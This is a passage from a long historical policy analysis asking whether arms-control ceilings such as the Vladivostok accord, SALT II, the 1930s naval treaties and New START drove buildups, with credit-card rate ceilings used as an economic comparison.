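The review gives three reasons why new weapons often arrived later than expected. Analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military needed, some programs ran into expensive technical trouble, and the Soviet Union slowed others to stay within arms control limits. The treaties may therefore have caused some of the gap between forecast and outcome. They can't have caused most of it, since even the forecasts that assumed compliance overestimated the number of new weapons.

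Intelligence forecasts continued to overestimate the pace of Soviet modernization. In April 1986 the CIA (1986) expected nearly all Soviet intercontinental weapons to be new or improved models by the mid-1990s. Three years later, its reviewers noted that the 1985 estimate had forecast a nearly complete replacement of the ICBM force within ten years, but only about 10 percent of the ICBMs were new after more than a third of that time.

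### Two forecasts from 1986

Reagan's decision to abandon the SALT limits gave analysts a reason to estimate Soviet forces with and without them. Five intelligence agencies prepared the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Strategic Forces in the 1990s in a No-SALT Environment* (1986) that September, at the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Soviet Union then had about 10,000 long-range warheads and bombs.

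| Projected Soviet warheads | 1990 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Within SALT II's numerical limits | about 12,000 | 14,000–15,000 |
| Without limits | 12,000–14,000 | 16,000–20,000 |

The limits might have made no difference in 1990. The larger gap in 1996 depended on the assumption, requested by the chairman, that Soviet leaders would choose to expand. The council itself did not think they necessarily would. It judged the increase that SALT II allowed "more than enough to meet reasonable military requirements," and it expected a bigger program to compete with Gorbachev's plans for Soviet industry.

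The council also said that an expansion would begin with the Soviet Union keeping older MIRVed missiles while deploying new ones, and would probably exceed the treaty's MIRV sublimits in 1987 or 1988. The number of Soviet MIRVed ICBMs instead fell slightly in both years. That fits the council's doubt that Soviet leaders wanted a bigger force, although they were also negotiating reductions at the time. The forecasts for 1996 can't be tested, because the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

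Dombey's *Forgoing SALT* (1986), written for the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that the United States would go from 10,500 warheads in 1986 to about 13,700 in 1996 while keeping to SALT-type limits, and that the Soviet Union would then have about 1,600 more than the United States. Both countries could modernize nearly everything they had.

Dombey's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many warheads the United States would have had without limits. The CIA had told Congress that an unconstrained Soviet Union could have 21,000 warheads by the mid-1990s. According to Dombey, that would be 6,800 to 7,400 more than the United States would have under its existing plans, which implies 13,600 to 14,200 American warheads. Keeping to the limits would therefore have reduced the planned American force by at most about 500 warheads.

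A real arms race would have been much more expensive. To match 21,000 Soviet warheads, the United States would have needed 867 more MX missiles, 36 more Trident submarines or 270 more bombers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. But within weeks of Dombey's paper, the National Intelligence Council put the chance of the Soviet Union exceeding 20,000 warheads at "very low." Dombey wrote that the two countries' future behavior "cannot be known" and did not present any of these numbers as a forecast.

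### How each side might have reacted

What the United States would have built without a ceiling is better documented than what the Soviet Union would have built. American officials wanted about 2,000 launchers before they had a ceiling, could have kept 2,250 without much trouble, and doubted that Congress would pay for a buildup. A reasonable estimate for the Soviet Union is 2,500 launchers, with about 2,800 possible if it had added mobile missiles to its existing force. No known Soviet plans support the highest American projections of 3,300 launchers and 14,000 ICBM warheads.

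These estimates treat each country's plans as fixed, but without an agreement those plans might have changed. *Watching the Bear*, a later CIA study of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, finds the same fault in the old intelligence estimates, whose analysts, with rare exceptions, ignored the possibility that Soviet programs were partly a reaction to American ones. Kissinger, by contrast, counted Soviet fear of a full-scale American arms race among his bargaining chips in October 1974. If the talks had collapsed and Congress had provided the money, the Pentagon might have kept its Polaris missiles and gone to 2,600 launchers, and Soviet designers might have had a better case for putting 38 warheads on an SS-18.

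It is uncertain how quickly any of this would have happened. The National Intelligence Council thought in 1986 that even a large American expansion would probably have little effect on the size of Soviet forces for ten years, because new programs take a long time to produce weapons. If that was also true in 1974, a Soviet reaction to the failure of the talks would have shown up mostly after 1985, when the Vladivostok limits were due to expire.

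## Growth outside the count and the price of Senate support

The Soviet Union had 115 more strategic launchers at the end of 1985 than at the end of 1974, but more than three times as many warheads. The United States had 141 fewer launchers and 28 percent more warheads. Critics blamed the ceilings for this growth. They said a limit on launchers pushed both countries to expand whatever it did not cover, and that American presidents had to promise new weapons to win Senate votes for arms agreements.

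### Warheads and launchers from 1972 to 1985

Norris and colleagues estimated how many warheads each country had for its missiles and bombers at the end of each year.

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2,167 | 7,601 | 2,207 | 2,573 |
| 1974 | 2,106 | 9,324 | 2,423 | 2,795 |
| 1979 | 2,086 | 10,800 | 2,548 | 6,571 |
| 1985 | 1,965 | 11,974 | 2,538 | 10,012 |

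Over these 13 years, the average number of warheads per launcher rose from 3.5 to 6.1 for the United States and from 1.2 to 3.9 for the Soviet Union. In 1997, Norris and colleagues revised their Soviet totals for these years, but none changed by more than 2 percent. The Pentagon published lower figures, such as 9,200 American and 6,000 Soviet warheads for January 1, 1980. Part of the difference is in the bombers, because the Pentagon did not want to reveal how many bombs its war plans called for. The Soviet estimates by Norris and colleagues are probably somewhat too high, because they assume that each missile carried its full load.

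The Minuteman III, an American ICBM, let the United States add warheads without adding launchers. In 1969 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs with 1,044 warheads. (The other ten missiles carried radio transmitters for broadcasting launch orders during a war.) In August 1970 the Air Force began replacing 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. Each replacement added two warheads, for a total of 1,100. By the end of 1975 the United States had 2,144 ICBM warheads and still had 1,054 launchers.

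The change at sea was larger. The Navy had 656 submarine missile tubes in both 1970 and 1979, but the number of warheads for them rose from 656 to 5,088, mainly because a Poseidon missile carried about ten. The Soviet Union later gained five warheads each time it replaced a single-warhead SS-11 with an SS-19.

The 1972 agreement did nothing to prevent this. NATO (1973) noted that the agreement's one important limit on missile quality concerned the size of ICBM silos.

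### Whether the ceilings sped up the growth

The number of American warheads grew fastest before Vladivostok, by about 1,090 a year from 1970 to 1974. It then grew by 295 a year until 1979 and by 196 a year until 1985. By the end of 1974 the Air Force had installed 450 of its 550 Minuteman IIIs. The slowdown can't be credited to the accord, since the program was nearly finished, but the accord clearly did not set off an American race in warheads.

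Soviet warhead growth sped up after the accord, from about 145 a year between 1970 and 1974 to 755 a year over the next five years. But the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974, and according to Podvig it was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Soviet engineers must have begun developing those missiles years before Ford and Brezhnev met.

A ceiling could still have sped up a program that already existed. If a country cannot add launchers, it can add missile warheads only by putting more on each missile, so a limit on launchers makes MIRVs more attractive. This incentive does not explain the American program, because the United States had stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, five years before it agreed to any limit. The explanation is more plausible for the Soviet Union, which was digging new silos until the 1972 agreement stopped it.

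Even there, the ban on new silos probably held the total down, since the Soviet Union could otherwise have kept its old SS-11s alongside the new missiles. Soviet planners also kept to the land-based warhead total they had chosen before Vladivostok. The ceilings may have influenced which silos held the warheads, but there is little sign that they raised the number.

*Making A Virtue of Necessity* (Norris and Cochran, 1990) calculates that the two countries had added more than 13,000 strategic warheads since 1972. It says negotiators set the launcher limits "largely to accommodate future programs." This is a serious criticism of the SALT agreements, but it means that the agreements permitted a buildup that was already planned.

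### Limits on warheads per missile

SALT II was the first agreement to limit how many warheads a missile could carry. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense Brown* (1979), the American military chiefs called "capturing Soviet fractionation potential" a fundamental objective. Fractionation means dividing a missile's throw weight among more, smaller warheads.

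The treaty limited each existing type of ICBM to the most warheads it had carried in a test by May 1, 1979, which was four for the Soviet SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with three, and it promised to keep to three.

Opponents doubted that anyone could check these limits. A speaker in *The SALT Syndrome*, a 1979 documentary by the American Security Council, objected that the United States could not tell for sure how many warheads were inside a Soviet nose cone. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT (1979)* includes the clip. The treaty partly avoided the problem by limiting flight tests, which each side could watch. In a test, a missile could not even simulate releasing more warheads than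 its type was allowed. The two countries also could not make room for extra warheads on an existing ICBM by using lighter ones than they had already tested.

Together with the limits on launchers, these rules indirectly limited warheads. A country could have up to 820 MIRVed ICBMs with at most ten warheads each, for a maximum of 8,200 warheads. By 1985 the Soviet Union had 818 such launchers, which would have held about 5,840 warheads if fully loaded. The limit was therefore about 40 percent higher than the number the Soviet force could carry.

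The submarine limit was looser still, because the treaty allowed up to 14 warheads on any submarine missile. If a country had put all 1,200 of its permitted MIRVed missiles on submarines, they could have carried 16,800 warheads. *Der Spiegel* warned in June 1979 that the treaty would let each country reach about 20,000 strategic warheads by 1985. At the end of 1985, the United States had about 12,000 and the Soviet Union about 10,000. Neither country treated the theoretical maximum as a goal, but this is a weak test of whether high ceilings licensed buildups, because neither had planned to build 20,000 by then.

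The limit on warheads per new missile is harder to interpret. The American MX and the Soviet SS-24 both carried ten, the most the treaty allowed on a new ICBM. Designers may have aimed for the limit or stopped at it, or negotiators may have chosen a number that suited missiles already under design. In any case, the limit let the United States match the ten-warhead load of the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile.

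### Accuracy, cruise missiles and medium-range weapons

SALT II defined a new type of ICBM by its dimensions, weight, throw weight, number of stages and kind of propellant. A missile counted as a new type if its length, diameter or weight changed by more than 5 percent. The definition did not cover guidance, so engineers could make an old missile much more accurate without using up the one new type their country was allowed.

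According to *Der Spiegel*, American technicians had already reprogrammed the Minuteman III to land within about 200 meters of its target instead of 360. The magazine compared this to a sixfold increase in explosive force. The explosive power needed to destroy a hardened target rises roughly with the cube of the miss distance, so reducing the miss by a factor of 1.8 has about the same effect as multiplying the explosive power by 5.8. From December 1979 to February 1983 the Air Force also replaced the 170-kiloton warheads on 300 Minuteman IIIs with 335-kiloton ones. Neither change increased the number of launchers or warheads.

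Long-range cruise missiles became a disputed class almost by accident. In the Los Angeles Times' *START With the Lesson of Vladivostok*, a nuclear weapons specialist on Ford's National Security Council staff writes that the Soviet side wrote up the Vladivostok terms. The text counted every "air-to-surface" missile with a range above 600 kilometers toward the 2,400 ceiling. The American side had meant to count only air-to-surface ballistic missiles, which neither country had. Kissinger and his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, reviewed a draft and suggested a few changes, but did not add the word "ballistic."

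The United States planned to put 12 to 20 cruise missiles on each B-52. Under the signed text, 100 of those bombers would have used up 1,200 to 2,000 of the 2,400 places under the ceiling. When Kissinger's staff explained the problem, he asked whether the program was necessary. Soviet negotiators refused to change the wording, and the dispute helped delay the treaty for years.

SALT II counted each bomber armed with long-range cruise missiles as one toward the limit of 1,320, and existing types of bomber could carry up to 20 of these missiles each. A country with 1,200 MIRVed missiles therefore had room for 120 such bombers, carrying up to 2,400 cruise missiles. The United States put about 1,600 cruise missiles into service between 1982 and 1987, by Norris and Cochran's count. Between 1974 and 1985 the American bomber force shrank from 396 to 297 aircraft, while the number of weapons for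 these aircraft rose from 3,556 to 4,104.

Money was probably the main reason for this increase, though it looks like displacement because it came in a class of weapons where the count was lenient. Carter canceled the B-1 bomber in June 1977, after promising to restrain defense spending, and turned to B-52s with cruise missiles to help fill the gap, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface*. The lenient count made that choice easier to keep. A separate protocol was stricter on cruise missiles launched from land or ships. Until the end of 1981, it barred both countries from deploying those with ranges above 600 kilometers, but still allowed tests.

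The clearest Soviet example is the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe but was not an ICBM. It used the first two stages of the SS-16, a mobile ICBM that the Soviet Union gave up under SALT II. The Soviet Union also agreed not to produce the SS-16's third stage, which kept it from turning SS-20s into ICBMs. Some production may have moved from the SS-16 to the SS-20, which did not count toward the ceiling. But the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in 1976, three years before the treaty, and the SS-20 could not replace a missile that could reach the United States.

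The gap remained after the signing. In June 1980 White House officials were still reviewing whether and how to negotiate over medium-range weapons, according to a memo written before a meeting on the subject (*Memorandum From Roger Molander, James Thomson, and Fritz Ermath*, 1980).

### What the Pentagon asked for after the 1972 agreement

A week after Nixon signed the first SALT agreements, his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, presented Congress with changes to the strategic weapons program. According to *Der Spiegel*, these included new Trident submarines with longer-range missiles, the B-1 bomber and bases for bombers, better warheads and improved intelligence systems. The magazine reports that the Pentagon got most of what it wanted.

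The requests were clearly connected to the agreement, which the Pentagon cited that summer as its reason for seeking technological superiority. But the B-1 was not a new idea, since the Air Force had chosen a company to build it in 1970. The agreement gave Laird a good moment to ask for weapons the services already wanted, and it may have helped him get the money sooner.

*Der Spiegel*'s numbers make the buildup look larger than it was. The magazine wrote that American delivery systems had increased from 1,710 to 2,058 since 1972, but the 1,710 left out bombers and included only missiles. It also cited the Pentagon's budget, which rose 34 percent, from $77.6 billion in 1972 to $104 billion in 1977. American consumer prices rose by about 45 percent over the same period, so the budget shrank after inflation as the Vietnam War ended. Spending on nuclear weapons could still have grown even as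 the total shrank.

Some opponents of SALT made the opposite complaint. Another speaker in *The SALT Syndrome* said agreements created "euphoria" and that Congress had not voted for more conventional weapons after SALT I and would not after SALT II. The overall budget fits this claim better than *Der Spiegel*'s, although the end of the war is a simpler explanation for both the budget and the mood.

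Congress and the president also did not have to keep paying for new weapons once the agreement was in force. The first Trident submarine, the *Ohio*, was not launched until April 1979, and by then Carter had canceled the B-1.

### The MX decision of June 1979

On June 8, 1979, ten days before the signing of SALT II in Vienna, the White House said Carter had decided to build a "full-scale" MX. Granum (1979), in *Remarks by the Deputy Press Secretary on the President's Decision on Deployment*, called it "as capable as any missile the Soviets can deploy" and pointed out that the treaty allowed it. He said the missile would be mobile so that it could survive an attack, and that it would improve the chances of deeper reductions in SALT III. The number deployed could depend on how those talks went.

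Granum did not mention the Senate, but three days later *Der Spiegel* wrote that Carter was prepared to accept the MX to win Senate approval. The attendance list for a National Security Council meeting on June 4, in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, gives this some support because it includes Hamilton Jordan, Carter's chief political aide, and Jody Powell, his press secretary. Their presence suggests that politics mattered, but a president would want his press secretary to understand any decision this large.

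Carter was short of votes for the treaty. In April Time had reported a count by Alan Cranston, the Senate majority whip, who found 50 senators for the treaty or leaning toward it, 30 against or leaning against, and 20 undecided. To reach 67, Carter had to keep all 50 and win 17 of the undecided, while his opponents needed only four more votes to block it. He also risked losing McGovern and his allies, who disliked accepting a new missile in exchange for arms control.

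The MX long predated this vote count. The Heritage Foundation's *Insuring Survivability* traces the case for it to 1973, when the Soviet Union had not yet deployed a MIRVed ICBM. The Pentagon then meant to protect its existing missiles by strengthening their silos and defending them with interceptors. In 1976, supporters of a new missile were still concerned with the declining effectiveness of American forces.

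Carter also protected the MX during the treaty talks. An earlier memorandum from Brzezinski, his national security adviser, records that the president preferred a limit on new missiles that would permit the MX, so in this case the planned missile influenced the treaty. In May 1979, two weeks before Carter's decision, a Senate committee supported spending on the MX but barred the Pentagon from using the money unless it explained by October 1 how it would move the missile around. The Press' *Senate panel backs Carter arms cash* (1979) describes two years of arguments over how to do this.

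Carter announced a plan on September 7, within the committee's deadline. Trucks would move 200 missiles along special roads in the western states, with 23 shelters for each missile. The projected cost was $33 billion, more than the $30 billion that Harold Brown had said the treaty would save over ten years. That cost counts against the treaty only if Carter would not have built the MX without the treaty, and Brown always said the country needed the missile either way.

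If the 200 MXs had replaced all 550 Minuteman IIIs, the United States would have had 350 fewer launchers but 350 more warheads, which would have counted as a reduction under a limit on launchers.

### The larger defense program of December 1979

In December 1979 Carter announced a five-year defense program that would raise spending faster than inflation. Nineteen senators, eight Democrats and 11 Republicans, then wrote to him about SALT II and praised what he and Brown had said about the program. They included John Warner, a Virginia Republican, and Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who had said that summer that his support for the treaty depended on larger defense budgets. Defeating the treaty took 34 votes, so the group would have needed 15 more.

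Carter's reply of December 17 comes closest to showing a bargain. In *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979), he welcomed the senators' praise for the defense program, offered to begin meetings soon and said he was confident of finding "the common ground" on which the Senate could ratify the treaty. He did not promise any weapon or sum of money in the letter, and the senators had raised other concerns, including the treaty's terms and the changing military balance. But both sides discussed the defense program and the treaty together.

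Carter had announced the program and answered the senators before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. The invasion therefore cannot explain why he proposed the program, though it can explain why the program survived.

### What might have happened without the treaty

The best argument against the claim that the United States spent more on arms to win Senate support is that American officials had other reasons to do so. The Soviet Union had about 1,590 ICBM warheads at the end of 1974, or three for every two American silos. Five years later it had almost 4,190, or four for every silo. Podvig argues that American officials exaggerated the resulting danger, but they believed it was real. It would have worried them at least as much without a treaty.

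The 1972 treaty on missile defenses may also have contributed to the MX. It prevented the United States from defending most of its silos with interceptors, which made a mobile missile more attractive. This effect did not depend on the ceilings on launchers.

The MX plan also depended on limiting Soviet warheads. Each of the 200 missiles was to have 23 shelters, so the Soviet Union would have had to attack all 4,600 shelters to be sure of hitting every MX. At two warheads per shelter, that would have taken 9,200 warheads, far more than the 6,420 it had on ICBMs in 1985. If the Soviet Union had been free to put 38 warheads on an SS-18, the shelters would have been much less useful. The Pentagon therefore had a military reason to want both the missile and the treaty, apart from any bargain with senators.

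Carter kept the MX after the Senate put the treaty aside in January 1980, when he no longer needed to win votes for it. This is weak evidence that he had not supported the missile only to win those votes, because the invasion of Afghanistan gave him a new reason to keep it at the same time. The Reagan administration dropped the shelters and put only 50 MXs in existing silos, completing the deployment in December 1988.

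The larger defense budget of December 1979 is therefore more likely than the MX to have been a concession for Senate votes. The missile had a long history, funding and a military purpose before Carter started counting votes, although the treaty may have affected when he approved it and how large he let it be. Carter proposed the larger budget when he needed the votes of undecided senators, some of whom had asked for it. Even so, the political pressure came from the need for 67 votes. A treaty with a lower ceiling would have needed just as many, and its opponents might have asked for more concessions.

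## Other limits set above existing levels

Ford said in 1974 that the United States had an obligation to keep its forces up to the Vladivostok ceiling, though no law required it. Congress had passed such a law in 1934, the Vinson-Trammell Act, which made the limits in two naval treaties the official size of the US Navy. The Navy then built towards those limits, and Germany built towards a limit it accepted in 1935. But the US Navy had stayed well below its limits for years before 1934, and Russia left unused most of the room it had to add launchers under the New START nuclear treaty of 2010. Economists have also tested whether ceilings become targets by studying credit card interest rates.

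### The US Navy before and after 1934

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers, and the London treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Both mainly capped the total tonnage of each class. The United States and Britain had equal limits for battleships and carriers, and Japan's were three-fifths as large. The American limits listed in the U.S. Navy Department's *Ships' Data, U.S. Naval Vessels* (1935) add up to 1,186,200 tons. A country could replace a ship once it was "overage," which meant 12 to 20 years old, depending on the class.

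According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Race* (1938), the United States deliberately stayed below its limits until 1934, hoping that other countries would follow its example. They did not, and by January 1929 Japan, Britain, France and Italy had laid down or paid for 400 naval vessels, many in classes the 1922 treaty left open, while the United States had started 11 (Walsh, *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, 1944). In July 1930 David Walsh, a senator from Massachusetts, asked the Senate to favor building by the end of 1936 most of the ships the treaties allowed, but he lost. In 1932 the Senate voted 44 to 21 for a bill to build up to the limits, but the House did not act on it.

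At the end of 1933 the Navy had 372 ships totaling 1,038,660 tons, or 88 percent of its limit. But 288 of them were overage, and the modern ships came to only 708,550 tons, or 60 percent of the limit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Genesis Modern Navy* (1966).

By then the politics had changed. In June 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt had put $238 million of unemployment relief money into 32 new warships. According to *Full Strength*, a January 1934 newspaper report on Papers Past, observers expected Congress to pass the Vinson bill because Roosevelt supported it and Japan was preparing to demand parity with the United States and Britain.

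The bill, *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy* (1934), became law on March 27. It fixed the size of the Navy "at the limit prescribed by those treaties." It authorized a 15,000-ton aircraft carrier, 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines, exactly matching the shortage of modern ships in each class. It also required the secretary of the Navy to submit cost estimates for these ships every year.

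In *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, Roosevelt (1934) played down the bill. He said it was "not a law for the construction of a single additional United States warship," since it provided no money, and that it approved building "up to and not beyond" the treaty limits. He hoped a conference in 1935 would agree on further reductions.

Congress did provide much of the money. The table gives the tonnage of modern ships in the four classes other than battleships. The "before" column is the limit minus the shortage that the Act authorized the Navy to fill, so it includes ships that Congress had already approved but the Navy had not finished. The 1939 column includes ships in a budget that was still before Congress when the U.S. Naval Institute published its figures.

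| Class | Treaty limit (tons) | Before the Act | Built or funded by June 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 120,000 | 135,000 |
| Cruisers | 323,500 | 323,500 | 330,770 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 50,800 | 139,970 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 17,170 | 55,498 |
| Total | 661,200 | 511,470 | 661,238 |

The 1939 total was only 38 tons above the original limits. It came that close partly by chance, because cruisers and submarines exceeded their limits while destroyers were still below theirs. The United States could exceed the limits in those two classes because other countries had invoked an "escalator clause" in the London treaty, which allowed it another 76,518 tons. Congress had used little of that extra tonnage by 1939.

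Battleships were far behind, with 210,000 tons out of an allowed 525,000. The London treaty had barred replacements until the end of 1936, so the Navy could not have built up to the limit sooner. The figure also overstates the gap, because the article stopped counting a battleship once the treaties allowed work on its replacement to begin, and nine old battleships had no replacement on order. With battleships included, the Navy had 73 percent of its original allowance, or 69 percent with the escalator clause. The article used the lower figure to argue that the United States was not in a naval race.

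Most of the new ships replaced old ones. The Evening Post's *The Leading Navies* (1937) gave the Navy Department's figure for the fleet in July 1937 as 1,083,330 tons. That was only 4 percent more than at the end of 1933. Walsh wrote that the Act modernized the Navy without materially expanding it. But the modern destroyer force almost tripled in tonnage, and the treaty limits set the size of that program.

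The treaty limits probably did not create the wish for a larger navy. Roosevelt had started 32 ships before the Act passed, and worry about Japan would have been a reason to build with or without a treaty. The limits gave Congress a number it could adopt without deciding for itself how large a navy the country needed. The treaties expired at the end of 1936, but the U.S. Congress' *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy* (1938) still started from their tonnages and added 265,412 tons, about a fifth.

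The 1938 article also contains an early version of the parity argument that critics later made about Vladivostok. According to the article, although the treaties set only maximums, they rested on ratios between navies, and a country that fell below its maximum upset the ratio. By "logical implication," each country had to keep its navy at the limit.

### Germany's 35 percent

On June 18, 1935, Britain agreed that Germany could have a navy 35 percent as large as its own. The Treaty of Versailles had until then held the German navy to a much smaller size, as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Anglo-German Naval Agreement* explains, so the new ceiling licensed a buildup. Germany could have submarine tonnage equal to 45 percent of Britain's, and could exceed that if it first told the British government and gave it a chance to discuss the matter, according to PHDN's copy of the Nuremberg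 judgment.

The new ceiling left Germany a lot of room to build. A newspaper report from that June, held in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, said that Germany had 12 destroyers of 800 tons each and could add 43,000 tons more. Germany's battleship allowance was 183,750 tons. This was 35 percent of Britain's 525,000-ton limit under the Washington treaty, so the allowance was calculated from what Britain was entitled to have.

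Germany had used about half of its battleship allowance when war began in September 1939. Its three older armored ships, nominally 10,000 tons each, and the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, at 31,300 tons each, totaled 92,600 tons. The *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz*, at 41,700 tons each, were still under construction and would bring the total to 176,000 tons, or 96 percent of the allowance.

These are the true sizes of the four new ships. Germany had told Britain that they were much smaller. Erich Raeder, who commanded the German navy, admitted this at his trial but said that Germany's total tonnage had stayed within the agreement until the war (Battleship Bismarck Website, *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, 1946). He had an obvious motive to say so, but the tonnage figures for battleships support his claim.

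According to testimony for Raeder's defense in Harvard Law School's Nuremberg archive, the German navy drew up a new building plan to match the 1935 agreement and set 1944–45 as its completion date because large ships took so much money and material. In June 1979 *Der Spiegel* cited the agreement as a precedent for SALT II, writing that the 1935 agreement's "astronomically high ceilings" gave Germany a further incentive to build ships.

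But Germany's naval ambitions predated the agreement. Hitler had granted the navy two of the ships in its 1934 budget, and in June of that year Raeder was already discussing how to make them larger. The agreement made a program of this kind legal and set its size. It also did not last long. On April 27, 1939, with its battleship program half finished, Germany renounced the agreement in a note that the World War II Database reproduces as *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* (1939). The breach had political causes, but a government content with 35 percent would have had less reason to give up its legal right to build that much.

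### Russia under New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, including those not in use, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty took effect on February 5, 2011, and gave the two countries seven years to meet the limits. The U.S. State Department said the limits were based on analysis by Pentagon planners, so they fitted American plans better than Russian ones.

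Russia began with 179 fewer deployed missiles and bombers than New START allowed. In the next table, the figures for the first data exchange come from *Some New START data released* (2011), and the later figures come from the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011) and its 2012 and 2013 editions.

| Deployed forces | Limit | Feb. 2011 | Sept. 2011 | March 2012 | March 2013 |
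|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian missiles and bombers | 700 | 521 | 516 | 494 | 492 |
| Russian warheads | 1,550 | 1,537 | 1,566 | 1,492 | 1,480 |
| US missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 822 | 812 | 792 |
| US warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,790 | 1,737 | 1,654 |

Russia fell further below the limit on missiles and bombers in the first two years. When the limits became binding in February 2018, the two countries together had 1,179, which was 221 below their combined allowance (Kristensen, 2018, *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect*). Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 540, so in more than 11 years Russia had added only 19 of the 179 that the limit allowed it to add.

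The same declaration listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The count had started only 13 below the limit, so this was hardly a buildup, but it suggests that Russian planners cared more about the warhead limit than the launcher limit. With almost three warheads per launcher, they could use nearly the whole warhead allowance with fewer than the 700 launchers allowed. Spreading the same warheads over more launchers would have given an enemy more targets to hit, which has some military value, but Russia evidently did not think it worth the cost.

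Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sharing these data. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. There are therefore no declared figures to show whether Russian forces grew after the limits ended.

### Credit card rates in the 1980s

In the 1980s many American states set a maximum interest rate for credit cards. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, asked whether lenders used that maximum as a common price. In the working-paper version, most lenders in the sample faced a state ceiling, and well over half of them charged exactly that rate.

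A lender that charges the legal maximum may do so because it would otherwise charge more. Suppose the ceiling is 18 percent. If a lender would otherwise charge 20, the ceiling is binding and lowers the rate. If competition would have brought the rate down to 16, the ceiling is not binding, and there must be another reason the lender still charges 18. One possibility is tacit collusion, in which rivals avoid undercutting each other without making an agreement. To do that, they need a price that they can all guess, and a ceiling written into state law is easy to guess. Economists call such a number a focal point, an idea developed by Thomas Schelling, who later criticized arms control for its interest in numbers.

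Knittel and Stango built a statistical model to separate the two explanations. They found that collusion at non-binding ceilings was common in the early 1980s but weakened by the end of the decade as lenders began to compete nationally. This is stronger evidence than anything in the arms cases, because they estimated what lenders would have charged without the ceiling, and historians have no comparable estimate for the Soviet Union's 818 MIRVed ICBMs.

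Collusion was more likely where a few lenders dominated the market or costs were high, and less likely where demand was strong or the ceiling was higher. A lender gains more by undercutting its rivals when the common rate is far above the competitive one, so lenders are less likely to collude at a very high ceiling. Critics of the Vladivostok accord assumed the opposite about arms ceilings, that a higher one would do more to encourage a buildup.

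Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* describes a later study of weekly gasoline prices in eight cities in eastern Canada from 1999 to 2007. Some of the cities were in provinces that had adopted price ceilings, and the study linked the ceilings to higher prices. One possible reason was that the ceilings served as focal points, but the researchers lacked the data on individual firms to confirm collusion.

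Credit card rates are an imperfect comparison for weapons. Lenders compete by lowering their rates, so a shared number keeps rates higher than they would otherwise be, whereas rival militaries compete by adding weapons, so a shared number could keep their forces smaller. The credit card result therefore gives some support to Ford and Kissinger, who said that both sides would have gone higher without a shared number. It supports their critics only if a country would have stayed below the ceiling on its own. Firms can also profit from going right up to a limit, as chip designers have under export controls, while a navy has to pay for every ship.

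### Four conditions for a limit to become a target

Four conditions might explain why some of these limits led those below them to build up and others did not. The United States appears twice in the table because its treaty limits stayed the same after 1930 while its policy changed.

| Case | Limit tied to national equality | Adopted in a domestic law or budget | Money available | Wanted more anyway | Rose to the limit |
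|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1922–33 | Yes | No | Little until 1933 | The Navy's supporters did, but Congress did not | No |
| US Navy, 1934–39 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in battleships |
| German navy, 1935–39 | No | Yes, in its building plan | Yes, but too little to finish quickly | Yes | About halfway in battleships |
| Russian launchers, 2011–22 | Yes | No clear sign of it | Probably limited | Apparently not | No |
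| Credit card lenders | No | State law set it | Matching it raised income | Yes | Over half did |

Equality was neither enough by itself to cause a buildup nor necessary for one. American supporters of a "treaty navy" could already appeal to parity with Britain in 1930 and 1932, but they failed both times. Russia accepted 361 fewer deployed missiles and bombers than the United States in 2011 and didn't try to catch up. Germany, however, built toward a limit that fixed its inferiority to Britain.

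The effect of putting a limit into law is harder to isolate, because the Vinson-Trammell Act coincided with new money and a growing fear of Japan. The American program was already nine months old when the Act passed, so the Act did not start it, but it seems to have helped keep it going. The secretary of the Navy had to submit estimates every year, so each budget began with the gap between the fleet and the treaty limit, and an official would have to justify leaving that gap open. Ford's talk of an obligation put similar pressure on his own budget, but it did not bind his successors.

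Money determined how quickly a country could fill its allowance, and sometimes whether it did. By 1939 the Act had authorized 141 ships, and Congress had funded or was about to fund 90 of them. Germany wanted to build but still expected to need about ten years to fill its allowance.

Every party that moved toward its limit already wanted more. That makes the fourth condition the best predictor of the four, but it also weakens the claim that ceilings cause buildups. If a government wanted the weapons before it had a ceiling, the ceiling may have affected the program's size and timing, and how easy it was to justify, without being the reason for it. None of the military cases shows a ceiling making a government want weapons it had not wanted before.

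By these standards, the number of American launchers was unlikely to rise after 1974. Ford could cite equality to justify a buildup, but he had little chance of getting the money and no plan for a larger force. Soviet MIRVed missiles were much more likely to increase, since Moscow had the money, a program under way and a strong wish for more. The number of land-based ones did rise almost to its limit.

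## How companies have responded to computing limits already in force

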